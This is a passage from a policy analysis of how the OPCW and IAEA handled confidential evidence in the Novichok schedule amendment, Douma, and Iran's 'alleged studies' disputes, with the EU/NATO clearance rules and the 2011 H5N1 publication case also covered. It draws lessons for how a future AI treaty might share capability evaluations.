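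According to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019), the Council considered the joint proposal on 14 January 2019, in a meeting of just over two and a half hours, and recommended adoption by consensus, with Russia dissociating itself from the decision. Shulgin told the meeting that one of the example chemicals might not exist. Russia had asked which scientific literature described it and whether the three sponsors had researched it themselves, and he said it had received no clear answers. The sponsors may have had good reason not to answer, since doing so could have revealed their own defensive research. But a government without such research could not easily tell whether they were protecting a secret or lacked evidence.

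The Council considered Russia's package of five groups of chemicals in February but did not approve it. OPCW staff had concluded that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, which require a chemical to be highly toxic and to have other properties that make it usable as a weapon. Nicola Stewart told the Council that British authorities had reached very similar conclusions (*Statement by Nicola Stewart*, 2019). According to CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, many delegations were content with the first four groups, but they could not approve those alone because Russia had submitted all five as a package.

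Members then had 90 days to object to the Council's decisions. Russia used this right to block the joint proposal, and Burundi used it to keep Russia's package under consideration. Both texts therefore went to the annual conference of all members. Russia suggested merging them, but the three sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the fifth group.

On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both texts together by consensus. Delegates applauded, as McLeish recounts in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. The changes took effect in June 2020 and were the first made to the schedules.

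The confidential Salisbury report only partly explains the agreement. It gave members a common account of the chemical, but Mirzayanov's published structures gave the sponsors much of what they needed to draft a proposal. Both sides also gained from the amendment. The West got broad versions of the two families listed, and Russia got two groups of its own on the list, including the agents the Americans had studied. Russia could support the amendment without accepting that it had attacked Skripal. Members remained divided over the budget, which partly paid for a new team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Two days after the applause, they adopted the budget by 106 votes to 19, with Russia and China among those against.

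Many of the diplomats had to learn chemistry to take part. OPCW scientists briefed them and found that newcomers understood drawings of molecules better than the chemical names in the proposals. The Scientific Advisory Board's minutes still record "a great need" to help decision-makers understand chemical information. Some member states, including Syria, wanted the board to draft a compromise, but under the treaty only states can propose changes. A small government that receives a confidential AI evaluation would have the same difficulty as those diplomats if nobody on its staff could judge how well the testers had elicited the model's abilities.

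### How listing families limited disclosure

A family entry describes a common molecular frame and the range of parts that may be attached to it. It can cover a very large number of chemicals without revealing which ones anyone has made or which would work best as a weapon. A list of individual agents reveals more, because each entry shows that governments regard that chemical as a serious threat. It also controls fewer chemicals, and Costanzi and Koblentz warn that the entry for the single Novichok from Russia's proposal leaves a loophole, since someone could develop an unlisted close relative.

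A chemical family inevitably includes chemicals that nobody has made, so an opposing state that demands proof can call the family speculative. Russia did this in April 2019, when its foreign ministry described one chemical in the joint proposal as "theoretical" (Arms Control Today, 2019). The sponsors could answer with evidence about particular agents, but that would disclose the details that a family entry is designed to leave out. They gave one example for each family, and OPCW staff planned to have both examples entered in the standard international registry of chemicals.

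The boundary of each chemical family had to become public because laboratories and companies must know what to declare. The OPCW did not disclose the details of Russia's proposal during the negotiations, but the US Department of Commerce did in August 2019, when it asked American businesses whether either proposal would affect their work. An AI threshold that binds private developers would also have to be public, because a company cannot comply with a limit it has not seen. Governments could still keep the test questions and results confidential.

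The amendment made public four new entries: the two broad families, the single agent and the agents the Americans had studied. It also made the Salisbury chemical easier to identify. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Paul van den IJssel*, van den IJssel (2019) told the Council on behalf of the Netherlands that the attackers in Britain had used a member of one of the two families. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Controlling Novichoks after Salisbury* (2019) also states that the proposals placed the agent in one of the families Mirzayanov described. Neither the schedule nor the OPCW's handbook of listed chemicals uses the word "Novichok". All four entries cover finished agents. Members added none of the ingredients for making them, which avoided telling potential makers what to buy but left suppliers of those ingredients with less guidance.

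In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. OPCW analysts found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but matched no entry on the list, broad as it was. The general ban still covered it because someone had used a toxic chemical to harm a person.

AI thresholds could follow the same pattern. Meta's threshold for an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network works like a family entry, because it describes a class of attack without revealing a working one. States could publish thresholds of this kind and share the test items and results confidentially. They would also need a general rule against releasing a model with a comparably dangerous ability that falls just outside the wording. Without that rule, a developer could comply with every threshold and still release something harmful.

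### The dispute over Douma

Confidentiality caused much more trouble in the OPCW's investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018. In its final report of March 2019, the investigating team found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It thought the chemical was probably chlorine, which might have come from two cylinders found at the scene. *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), an analysis of the affair, explains that Syria denied any attack. Russia supported the denial, and defenders of the Syrian government claimed that the OPCW had manipulated evidence to justify American-led air strikes.

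In May 2019 an internal engineering assessment appeared on the website of a group critical of the official account. The OPCW inspector who wrote it argued that the cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. WikiLeaks published an internal email in November and five more documents in December. By then, supporters of a second dissenter had spent several weeks presenting his claims on social media as established fact, before anyone outside the OPCW could see the documents behind them.

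The dissenters argued that the OPCW had dismissed serious doubts. One inspector told a meeting that, by July 2018, the team had "serious misgivings that a chemical attack had occurred" (record circulated by the United Nations, 2020). He spoke respectfully of his former colleagues and did not regard himself as a whistleblower. He wanted specialists to settle the matter through science and engineering.

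The OPCW's Deputy Director-General, Melono, led an inquiry into the leak with help from two outside investigators, according to her *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing* (2020). The investigators interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) gives their findings on two former staff members, called Inspector A and Inspector B.

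Inspector A wrote the engineering assessment. According to the inquiry, he had a minor supporting role and was not a member of the investigating team. After his superior told him not to contact outsiders, he recruited university professors to help and led them to believe that the OPCW had officially engaged them. He gave them a memory stick that he said held only public material, but a forensic examination found Highly Protected files on it. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know its contents.

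Inspector B did belong to the team, but he never left its command post in Damascus because he had not finished his training for field work. He raised concerns about a draft of the interim report, then agreed in writing to the version the OPCW released. After leaving the organisation in August 2018, he kept discussing confidential information with staff. The inquiry judged both men's breaches serious. Both had refused to cooperate, and the inquiry found too little evidence that either had sent the assessment to the website.

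On the substance, the OPCW mainly answered that both men had missed most of the investigation. During the investigation's last seven months, the team did most of its analysis, examined many witness interviews and received laboratory results. It also consulted three independent experts, in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy.

### Why outsiders could not settle it

That answer is a strong reason to doubt the dissenters, but people outside the OPCW had not seen the later evidence either. Four of the six documents on WikiLeaks concerned the interim report, according to *Leaked OPCW documents*. They showed that staff had disagreed in mid-2018, but not whether the later laboratory results and expert studies had answered the objections. The need-to-know rule also made the disagreement harder to resolve inside the organisation, because it kept Inspector A from seeing evidence that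 might have changed his mind. The OPCW then cited his lack of access as a reason to discount his work.

The breach inquiry could not settle the question because it examined how two people had handled documents, and an inspector who breaks the rules can still be right about a cylinder. Although the OPCW followed its own procedure, critics could also easily object that a senior official was judging people who had accused her organisation of a cover-up. Member states could at least question the findings. Syria did so in April 2020, when its Mission to the OPCW sent the organisation a list of questions and asked for them to be published (*Note Verbal*, 2020).

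The published facts favour the OPCW on balance, mainly because neither dissenter had worked with the full body of evidence. In January 2023 the OPCW team responsible for identifying attackers found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped the cylinders. This finding added detail to the official case but was unlikely to persuade anyone who had already stopped trusting the OPCW.

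Confidential circulation could work more easily in Salisbury because the central question was narrow. Chemists can test a sample for a particular substance, and separate laboratories can repeat the test. Members then received the same report and could discuss it with the people who had done the work. In Douma, investigators had to combine witness accounts, damage to buildings, samples and computer models, and competent people could weigh them differently. A full report would still have helped members follow the reasoning, but no single measurement could have settled the argument.

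AI evaluations raise both kinds of question. An independent tester with access to the same model can repeat a test and check the score. But members would have to judge whether the original testers tried hard enough to draw out the ability, and they would probably argue about this as they argued about the cylinders.

An AI treaty body could prepare for this by letting any evaluator assigned to a case submit a written dissent. Every member would receive the dissent under the same protection as the main report. The majority would have to reply and identify any evidence the dissenter had not seen. Members could then ask for that evidence or send their own experts. Some staff might still leak, but governments would no longer depend on leaks to learn that the evaluators had disagreed.

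## What does the nuclear inspectorate show its member states?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, called safeguards, to check that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a right to see one another's declarations, but IAEA members leave more of the judging to the agency's secretariat, whose staff see the evidence and give governments mainly their conclusions.

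According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012), the secretariat's file on a country may contain the country's declarations, data from the secretariat's own inspections, commercial satellite images, records of nuclear trade and smuggling, and intelligence from other governments. Staff compare the declarations with everything else in the file, which a diplomat who receives only the final report cannot do.

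### What paragraph 5 allows

Most countries without nuclear weapons have a safeguards agreement that follows a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces it. Paragraph 5 of the model text begins by barring the IAEA from publishing information it obtains while carrying out the agreement, or passing it to "any State, organization or person".

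The exceptions are the Board of Governors, the IAEA's main policymaking body, and staff who need the information to do their jobs. They may receive "specific information" about safeguards in a country, but only as far as the IAEA needs to share it to fulfil its responsibilities. The public may receive only summarised information on the nuclear material under safeguards, and only if the Board decides to release it and the states directly concerned agree.

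Paragraph 5 permits sharing, whereas the chemical treaty requires it. A Board member therefore cannot cite paragraph 5 to demand a particular inspection report. The text also does not define how much information is necessary, so the Director General, who heads the secretariat, has wide discretion over what goes into a report.

The rule on publication used to be looser. Under the IAEA's 1960s safeguards system, the Board could publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards without asking the states concerned. It needed their agreement only to publish additional information.

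If a state regards a facility's design as particularly sensitive, it can also ask inspectors to study the drawings on its own premises, rather than at the IAEA's offices, as long as they can easily come back to look again. The IAEA also needs the state's consent to the inspectors it assigns there. These protections help explain why governments accept inspections, but they give other countries less access to the evidence.

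### Who sits on the Board

The Board has 35 members, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. The Board designates 13 of them, and the General Conference of all member states elects the other 22, choosing 11 each year. The Board generally meets five times a year. The 2023–2024 Board included small countries such as Burkina Faso, Costa Rica and Namibia alongside the United States, Russia and China.

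Under the IAEA's Statute, the designated seats go to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, so the same large nuclear states stay on the Board almost permanently. If the other 167 or so of the IAEA's roughly 180 members took equal turns in the elected seats, each would serve a two-year term about once every 15 years. Regional quotas make the real wait longer for some countries and shorter for others.

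Paragraph 5 makes no exception for IAEA members outside the Board, but in practice they see much more than the text suggests. The secretariat posts the Director General's reports on GovAtom, a restricted website that delegations from all member states can use, and it has invited states outside the Board to technical briefings. But these practices are only customs, and a country without a Board seat would have little legal ground to complain if they ended.

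Reports on politically important cases often reach the public too. In February 2008 the IAEA announced that its latest report on Iran was restricted unless the Board decided otherwise. On 24 September that year, the Board released a report that described an inspection three weeks earlier, on 3 September (IAEA, 2008).

### Why the IAEA takes intelligence from governments

After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme from its inspectors. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) describes how the agency then shifted from routinely checking declared sites towards searching for secret ones, and came to rely more on information from others.

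Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence agencies are better than inspectors at finding the first signs of hidden work, but that an international inspectorate has the legitimacy to visit the site and confirm or disprove the suspicion. He considers the exchange of information between them critical to verification, despite the risks to both sides.

Inspectors may be unable to properly test what they receive. Hibbs explains that a government may degrade photographs of a suspected site before giving them to the IAEA, which keeps the camera's capabilities secret but makes the pictures harder to authenticate. The agency also has much less chance of questioning the person who stole a document than of asking the managers of a public database about an odd entry.

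The secretariat can still reject intelligence it is given. In 2003 Director General Mohamed ElBaradei concluded that intelligence on renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine, although powerful members were relying on it. He was right, and most governments could not have examined those claims themselves. This case is probably the best argument for giving the evidence to an independent staff.

### The "alleged studies" on Iran

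A hard test of this arrangement began in 2005, when the IAEA received documents that appeared to describe Iranian research on a nuclear weapon. The "alleged studies", as the agency called them, involved converting uranium into a compound called green salt, testing high explosives, and redesigning the part of a missile that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere.

The United States and several other governments supplied the material, but how they got it is disputed. An unnamed official cited by Common Dreams (2009) said that the Americans first claimed the documents came from an Iranian's laptop, then retreated from that account. In another version, the wife of an Iranian recruited by German intelligence smuggled them out on electronic media. Iran called the documents forgeries.

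The suppliers of the documents decided what Iran could see. In his March 2008 *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, ElBaradei explained that the agency had given Iran technical information on all the allegations since 2005 and had shown it actual documents on green salt in 2006. The agency received permission to show Iran the other documents only in February 2008. The Arms Control Association's news article *IAEA* dates the permission to 15 February, about two and a half years after the agency received the documents.

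Ten days later Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's head of safeguards, presented the evidence to diplomats at a closed technical briefing in Vienna. He told them several countries' intelligence agencies had provided corroborating evidence, according to a participant's notes described in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran papers imply atomic subterfuge*. Some documents concerned changes that would let a large warhead on Iran's Shahab missile explode about 600 yards above its target. Heinonen suggested this would make sense only for a nuclear warhead. The diplomats also watched an Iranian video of mock-ups of the missile part.

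Arms Control Wonk's *Briefings on Iran's Weaponization Work* (2008) traces how details of the closed briefing reached news agencies and then the *Washington Post* within a week. Its writer, Jeffrey Lewis, also warned of an "echo chamber" when several governments appear to corroborate one another. Their agreement adds little if they share a source. Lewis pointed out that newspapers had first reported the detail about the missile in March 2005.

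In April an American research group published a diplomat's unofficial notes of the whole session. According to Iran Nuclear Watch's *ISIS Publishes IAEA Nuclear Briefing Notes* (2008), other delegations had checked the notes, but the IAEA had not.

### Could Iran answer evidence it was not allowed to keep?

Under a work plan agreed in August 2007, the IAEA would give Iran access to the documents, and Iran would give its assessment once it had received all of them. Iran later complained that it had too little time to respond to the new material before the February briefing. In an AFP report carried by SpaceWar, Britain's ambassador, Simon Smith, dismissed the complaint, saying that the questions were old and that Iran's answers were still incomplete and evasive.

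Smith was right about the questions, since Iran had known of the allegations for years. But Iran had ten days to study some of the original documents behind them before diplomats heard the case against it, and the UN Security Council was due to vote on further sanctions a week after that.

Iran also did not get copies of the material. In June 2008, ElBaradei told governments that the agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and was "unfortunately not authorized to provide copies to Iran" (ElBaradei, 2008, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*). A state that is shown a document in a meeting can deny what it describes, but to show that the document is forged, it may need a copy and time to compare the letterheads, reference numbers and signatures with those in its own archives. The lack of paper originals also made forensic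 tests harder for the IAEA.

ElBaradei wanted the suppliers to release the papers that would not help anyone build a weapon, especially those that seemed to connect the three kinds of research. Those connections were central to the case because a government can explain explosives tests or missile work as conventional military research, and Iran said that some of the studies concerned only conventional weapons. That explanation is much less convincing if the same managers ran the missile work and the uranium project.

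The usual reply is that a copy can expose whoever provided it. In a draft chapter, *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue that a government that learns how others discovered its secret can change its behaviour. It may switch communication channels, move equipment away from a site under observation, or imprison or kill an informant. The United States published spy photographs of Soviet missiles during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a CIA memo afterwards complained that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

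They also explain that this argument fails when disclosure would do little harm, either because the other side cannot adapt or because it already knows how the information got out. By 2008, some of the Iranian material had been in newspapers for three years, so its general content was hardly a secret. An exact copy could still have endangered a source if small differences between versions showed who had held it. The danger to a source was therefore a better reason for withholding copies than for withholding descriptions.

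Giving Iran copies of weapon designs might also have taught it something if the documents were forgeries, though not if they were genuine, since Iran would already have had the designs. ElBaradei's proposal avoided this problem by covering only documents that were not sensitive in this way, and the suppliers could at least have agreed to share those.

The lack of copies does not excuse all of Iran's conduct. ElBaradei also reported that Iran had not given inspectors all the documents and interviews they requested, or substantive explanations for its denials. Iran could have arranged an interview with one of its own engineers without having a copy of the foreign file.

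### What the IAEA published in 2011

ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, made much more of the case public. A long annex to his report of 8 November 2011 covered detonators, computer models of nuclear explosions, possible preparations for a test and work on a missile warhead. Amano wrote that more than ten countries had supplied information, and concluded that Iran had carried out activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device. This was a large change from June 2008, when ElBaradei told the Board that he had no information on the actual design or manufacture of a weapon's nuclear components, apart from one document on uranium metal.

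The report reached the public partly through the United Nations. In 2010 the Security Council had asked the Director General to send it all his reports on Iran. The Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2011), which has the same date as the report, circulated it as a document for general distribution.

Hibbs describes publication as "a calculated risk". It let every government read the reasoning but not inspect the underlying documents, and it did not persuade the countries that distrusted the documents' suppliers. Russia objected strongly. Its diplomats had begun calling the IAEA's methods "intelligence-driven", and worried that bad information could give the United States and its allies a pretext to interfere in places where Russia had interests.

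A year later, officials from a country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press a graph of calculations about the power of a nuclear explosion. Hibbs thought it likely that the IAEA had already seen the graph and discussed whether it was real. The agency had to keep its evidence confidential, so Amano would neither confirm nor deny knowing of the graph, while the country behind the leak was free to publish the item that suited its case.

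Some governments wanted the Board to regulate these exchanges. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a call for a formal mechanism to govern how states provide intelligence and how the secretariat handles it. Russia's representative accepted in 2014 that the secretariat may use any relevant information, including from other countries. The remaining dispute was over how the secretariat should check the information and who should oversee the process.

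### Iran's complaints about leaks

Iran objected that it saw too little of other countries' evidence, but it also wanted them to see less of its own. In 2005 it protested that Western media obtained restricted reports before Board meetings, and in 2013 the IAEA circulated another Iranian complaint about confidentiality. Iran's fullest statement of its concerns about confidentiality is a 20-page letter in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021).

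According to the 2021 letter, more than 1,000 people from all member states could open confidential reports on GovAtom, including some who had left their diplomatic posts. Iran also objected to the amount of detail in the reports. Its agreement allowed the IAEA to publish summaries measured in "effective kilograms", a unit that combines the amount of material with its type and enrichment, but the reports gave quantities in grams and described the construction of facilities. Iran also accused former officials of breaching confidentiality, naming Heinonen.

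| Recipient | What paragraph 5 permits | What happened in Iran's case |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards staff | Information their duties require | Access to the evidence, including foreign intelligence |
| Board members | Specific information, as far as necessary | Detailed reports and technical briefings |
| Other IAEA members | No exception for them | The same reports through GovAtom |
| The public | Summaries on nuclear material, if the Board decides and the states concerned agree | Whole reports, through Board decisions, the Security Council or leaks |

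Iran has a reasonable case on the wording of paragraph 5, which requires the consent of the states concerned even for a published summary. The Board released full reports without that consent. The argument for publication rests more on Iran's history of concealment and the Security Council's involvement than on the safeguards agreement. Other governments could hardly judge a dispute that might lead to sanctions or war if they received only a total in effective kilograms.

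Iran proposed that the IAEA mark all reports on it as confidential, publish them only with its consent, and give them only to Board members. About 145 countries would have lost regular access to them. These proposals would have been worse for an outside state than the leaks. Iran also suggested a confidentiality commission like the one that settles disputes in the chemical weapons system, which would have helped without reducing anyone's access.

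According to the letter, Iran asked the IAEA in 2005 to consider the threat of armed attacks on its nuclear sites. Israel and the United States bombed several of these sites in June 2025. The attacks make it harder to dismiss Iran's concern as a pretext, though they do not show that the attackers used the IAEA's reports in choosing their targets.

That month, Director General Rafael Grossi told reporters that confidential IAEA documents had ended up with the Iranian authorities some years earlier, and Iranian officials accused the agency of passing sensitive information to Israel. After the attacks, Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Other member states could not check either claim from the public record, but the dispute helped end the inspections they all relied on.

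### Does better protection bring in more intelligence?

The main argument for the IAEA's secrecy is that governments would otherwise keep what they know to themselves. Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested this argument in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They argue that a state often wants to expose another's violation but fears losing the source that revealed it. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme, but withheld them even though publishing them might have brought international pressure on Pakistan. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can ease this dilemma if it can use the information without spreading it widely.

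The study combines new data on intelligence that states gave to the IAEA with an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. Its historical files come from the CIA's public reading room, the US National Archives, the IAEA and two research archives (Carnegie and Carson, *Replication Data for* the article). The study found that states shared more intelligence after the IAEA strengthened its ability to protect it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. *Nuclear Proliferation*, a chapter of Carnegie and Carson's book (2020), reports the same result.

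It is plausible that better protection of confidential information led governments to share more, but its effect is hard to separate from those of other changes at the IAEA. Iraq's hidden programme gave governments a strong new reason to share intelligence in the 1990s, and the agency began to look for undeclared sites. In 1997 the Board endorsed a stricter confidentiality regime. Iran's letter notes that the drafters of the Additional Protocol, which widened inspectors' powers, assumed that the Board would adopt the regime before or together with the protocol. Governments may have shared more because the IAEA could now do more with a tip. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but cannot fully solve it when one organisation changes several things at about the same time.

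It is also uncertain whether better protection led to more sharing, because states that already planned to share intelligence had reason to demand better protection first. The increase is hard to measure because much of the sharing is secret. If stronger protection hides more of the exchanges from researchers, the data would understate the true increase, which would make the finding more convincing. But American archives may contain much more about what Washington shared than about what Moscow or Beijing did.

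The fall in suspected facilities is weaker evidence. Better intelligence may have stopped secret projects or discouraged new ones, but governments may also have hidden their projects better or given them up for other reasons. A book by the same researchers adds some support, since it finds similar behaviour in war crimes trials, trade disputes and foreign investment. Overall, the research gives good reason to believe that protecting confidential information makes it easier to share, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much more information a new AI body would receive if it had equally strong rules.

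Carnegie and Carson also warn that this arrangement gives well-informed states "a subtle form of influence", because they can choose which violations to reveal and when. The Iranian case fits this warning. The suppliers controlled when Iran saw the originals, and they gave permission less than three weeks before a vote on sanctions. The timing does not prove a political motive, because the IAEA's work plan with Iran was also nearing its end, but neither Iran nor most Board members could find out whether there was one.

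### Delegated judgement compared with circulation

The chemical weapons system gives a small state papers it can show to its own experts, while the nuclear inspectorate gives it the judgement of inspectors who have seen more than any treaty would circulate, including intelligence that no supplier would send to 180 capitals. A government with few specialists may gain more from a good judgement than from a file it cannot interpret. But if the Director General makes a mistake, that government has little evidence with which to challenge him.

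An AI treaty could have a secretariat hold the transcripts and known safeguard weaknesses, and give every member a right to see the less dangerous parts of the file. That would avoid the main defect of the IAEA's rules, which leave most members dependent on custom for access. The secretariat would also depend less on the honesty of whoever supplied the evidence than the IAEA did over Iran, because its evaluators could repeat an AI test, while the IAEA had no similar way to check a stolen file.

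The secretariat would still depend on the supplier for access. A company or its government could offer an older version of the model, allow access for only a few days, or delay it until just before a decision. The secretariat should record when it asked for access, when it got access and what the supplier refused, and send that record to every member. The record would contain nothing that could help an attacker, and it would let outside states see some of the influence that Carnegie and Carson describe.

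A treaty would also need a rule for accusations based on intelligence. Suppose one government tells the secretariat that a laboratory in another country has secretly trained a model above an agreed threshold. If the accused government had to answer documents it could not examine, it would be in Iran's position. The treaty could require the accusing government to release the harmless parts of its evidence within a fixed period. If it refused, the secretariat could still investigate, but would have to identify in its report each finding that rested on evidence the accused had not seen.

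The IAEA's Board would be a poor model for deciding who receives the reports. If the most advanced countries held the designated seats, developer states would always be on the board. An outside state that waited 15 years for a turn would miss many generations of models, and five meetings a year would be too few for urgent decisions about a release. The secretariat would have to report to all members at once, even if a smaller board made the decisions.

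## Can a state send a cleared representative to see the evidence?

A government that does not want to depend on a secretariat's conclusions could send its own cleared expert to read the evidence in a room the developer state controls and report to a minister at home. The developer state may accept this more readily than circulating the documents, because it has to trust one named reader instead of every office that would handle them in another capital. The outside state gets the opinion of someone who works for it, unlike an international inspector.

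### The observer in a chemical challenge inspection

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that requests a challenge inspection of another member can name an observer in its request. OPCW inspectors carry out the inspection, and neither state's nationals may join their team. But under the convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the observer may be a citizen of the requesting state or of a third country. The inspected state should accept the observer "as a rule". If it refuses, the inspectors record the refusal in their final report, which goes to every member.

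National law can explicitly allow a state to refuse an observer. *Observer*, a provision of Saint Lucia's law (Attorney General's Chambers), lets a national board exclude the observer by written notice.

An observer who gets in has few powers. According to the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host decides how much of the site the observer sees. The observer may make recommendations, and the inspectors decide how far to follow them. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings during the inspection. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it, and the requesting state pays for the observer's stay.

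The observer may contact the home embassy at any time. This matters because the inspectors put the details of the suspected violation in an appendix that stays with OPCW staff, so the observer may be the only person working for the requesting government who learns some of them. The host supplies the means of communication, though, so a cautious observer would assume that someone might be listening.

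OPCW policy makes the requesting state "fully responsible" for the observer's compliance with confidentiality rules and requires it to have penalties for leaks comparable to those for its own officials. The policy treats the observer as the state's representative, so the government may receive the observer's information but must protect it like any other confidential OPCW material.

These rules remain untested. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called a request for a challenge inspection "uncharted territory", and no member had made one in the two decades since the treaty took effect. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not ask for an inspection. States are probably reluctant partly because a request is a public accusation, which embarrasses the accuser if inspectors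 find nothing. An AI treaty could avoid that problem by making visits routine whenever a developer reports a result near a capability threshold.

The observer's right to make recommendations would be especially useful for AI, because a representative who accompanied independent evaluators could ask them to run the model again with a larger computing budget. A representative who only read the developer's file could notice a missing test but could not get anyone to run it.

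### Whose vetting counts?

A security clearance certifies that the authorities have investigated a person and that the person may see secrets up to a stated level until a stated date. Under the Council of the EU's *Security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013), the investigation aims to obtain assurance that "nothing adverse is known" about the person. Each EU country's own authorities carry out these investigations. A foreign government could not easily repeat one, because the person's police records, bank accounts and former employers are usually in their home country, but it can examine that country's vetting system.

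The EU checks an outside country's security before regularly sharing secrets with it. The two sides normally sign a security of information agreement, and each names a registry, an office through which classified documents enter and leave. EU officials then visit the partner to examine its laws, its security measures in practice and its procedures for clearing people. Under an annex to the Council of the EU's rules, a security committee uses their report to set the highest classification level the partner may receive, and can set a separate limit for electronic exchange. EU officials may visit again after a serious leak.

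Even a partner that passes the security check has no right to a particular document. The Council of the EU decides case by case whether to share one, weighing the content, the partner's need to know and the advantage to the EU. If someone else produced the document, they must first consent in writing. A developer state that copied this arrangement could approve an outside state's security and still never show it an evaluation.

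NATO has had more flexible rules. An older version of its security directive normally required an outside country to have an agreement with NATO and pass a survey by NATO's security office before receiving secrets. A NATO member could also sponsor an outside country, which then promised to protect NATO's secrets as strictly as its agreement with the sponsor required. In exceptional cases, the country's written assurance could be enough if the release supported a military operation. NATO reviewed each document so that the recipient got only what it needed, and marked some with the recipient's name, for example "Releasable to Chile".

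Sponsorship would suit an outside state that has no agreement with a developer state but has one with the developer state's ally. The ally could vouch for the outside state's representative. A leak by the representative would damage the ally's own standing, so the ally would have good reason to check the vetting carefully.

These agreements take a long time, and few countries have one with the EU. Australia signed in January 2010, but its agreement took effect only in July 2011. A list by the Council of the EU (2019) named 12 outside countries, including the United States, Israel, Serbia and Ukraine, but none in Africa or Latin America. By March 2026 the EU had more than 15 agreements, according to the Council of the EU's *Security and defence partnerships*. Even countries on good terms with the EU need one. India and the EU signed a security partnership in January 2026, but they were only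 starting to negotiate the exchange of secrets, as Lokmat Times' *India-EU Security and Defence Partnership to expand cooperation across Indo-Pacific* reported.

A government that waits for a dangerous model before it starts negotiating will be too late. Poorer states will find it hardest to build a vetting system. The EU has an emergency procedure that would help when no agreement exists. The member states' ambassadors can approve a single release after hearing from the security committee, even if the committee advises against it. They can choose to release only part of a document or, with the originator's consent, a version that does not reveal its source. The recipient must promise in writing to protect the material.

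A clearance also gives the host less reassurance than it may appear to. It shows that a government trusts its official, but a loyal official may pass on everything if that government orders it. Vetting reduces the danger from bribery, blackmail and carelessness but doesn't stop a government that wants to steal the evidence, so the host must also limit what the representative sees and takes away.

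### Reading the file and taking notes

The host can show the evidence most safely in a secure room on its own territory. NATO describes a type of secure area where guards or locks control every entrance, only cleared and specifically authorised people may enter alone, and everyone else needs an escort. A government building would be better than the developer's office, where company staff could see which pages worried the visitor. A room in the outside state's embassy would give the visitor more privacy, but the host would lose control of the copy.

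The representative will not have time to read everything. The hypothetical cyber test described earlier would produce 200 transcripts, and a single one may be too long to read in full. The representative therefore needs software to search the transcripts and the right to choose a sample. Chemical inspectors have a similar method for sensitive sites, called random selective access, in which the host asks them to pick a certain number of buildings to enter.

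A fairly small sample can uncover a common fault. Suppose broken tools, rather than lack of ability, caused the model to fail in 20 of the 200 attempts. A reader who picks 22 transcripts at random has more than a 90% chance of finding at least one of those failures, but may find none if the developer picks the 22.

The representative should be allowed to write down some parts of the evidence but not others. Under OPCW policy, staff can give each paragraph its own classification level, which makes it easier to pass on the less sensitive parts. If an AI file were marked this way, the representative could copy out the threshold, the scores and the computing budgets, but not working attack methods.

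Someone would still have to check the notes before the representative took them away. That reviewer should have a short deadline and a written list of what to remove, such as exploit code or pathogen details. The list should not include criticism of the evaluators. The representative should also be free to tell the minister that the reviewer removed something and roughly what it was about.

### Why the bird-flu plan was dropped

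In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* reporting that altered forms of H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

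American officials planned to give the missing details to people who needed them, such as scientists monitoring wild viruses for the same changes. The editor of *Science* said the journal's response would depend heavily on the government having a clear plan for sharing them.

In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. They had not agreed on who would hold the details, who would approve requests, or what conditions recipients would have to accept. Most preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full.

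The law made the plan harder to carry out. Since 1985, American policy had been either to classify federally funded basic research or to leave it largely unrestricted, and the plan did neither. One of the laboratories was in the Netherlands, where the government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to the journal.

Opinions about the danger changed too. The researchers revised their papers and explained that the altered viruses were less deadly in laboratory animals than early reports had suggested. In March the American panel voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and by 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Both papers had been published by the end of June.

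The plan failed because no organisation was ready to run it, and a few months were not enough to create one. As a result, nobody found out whether restricted access could have kept the details secret.

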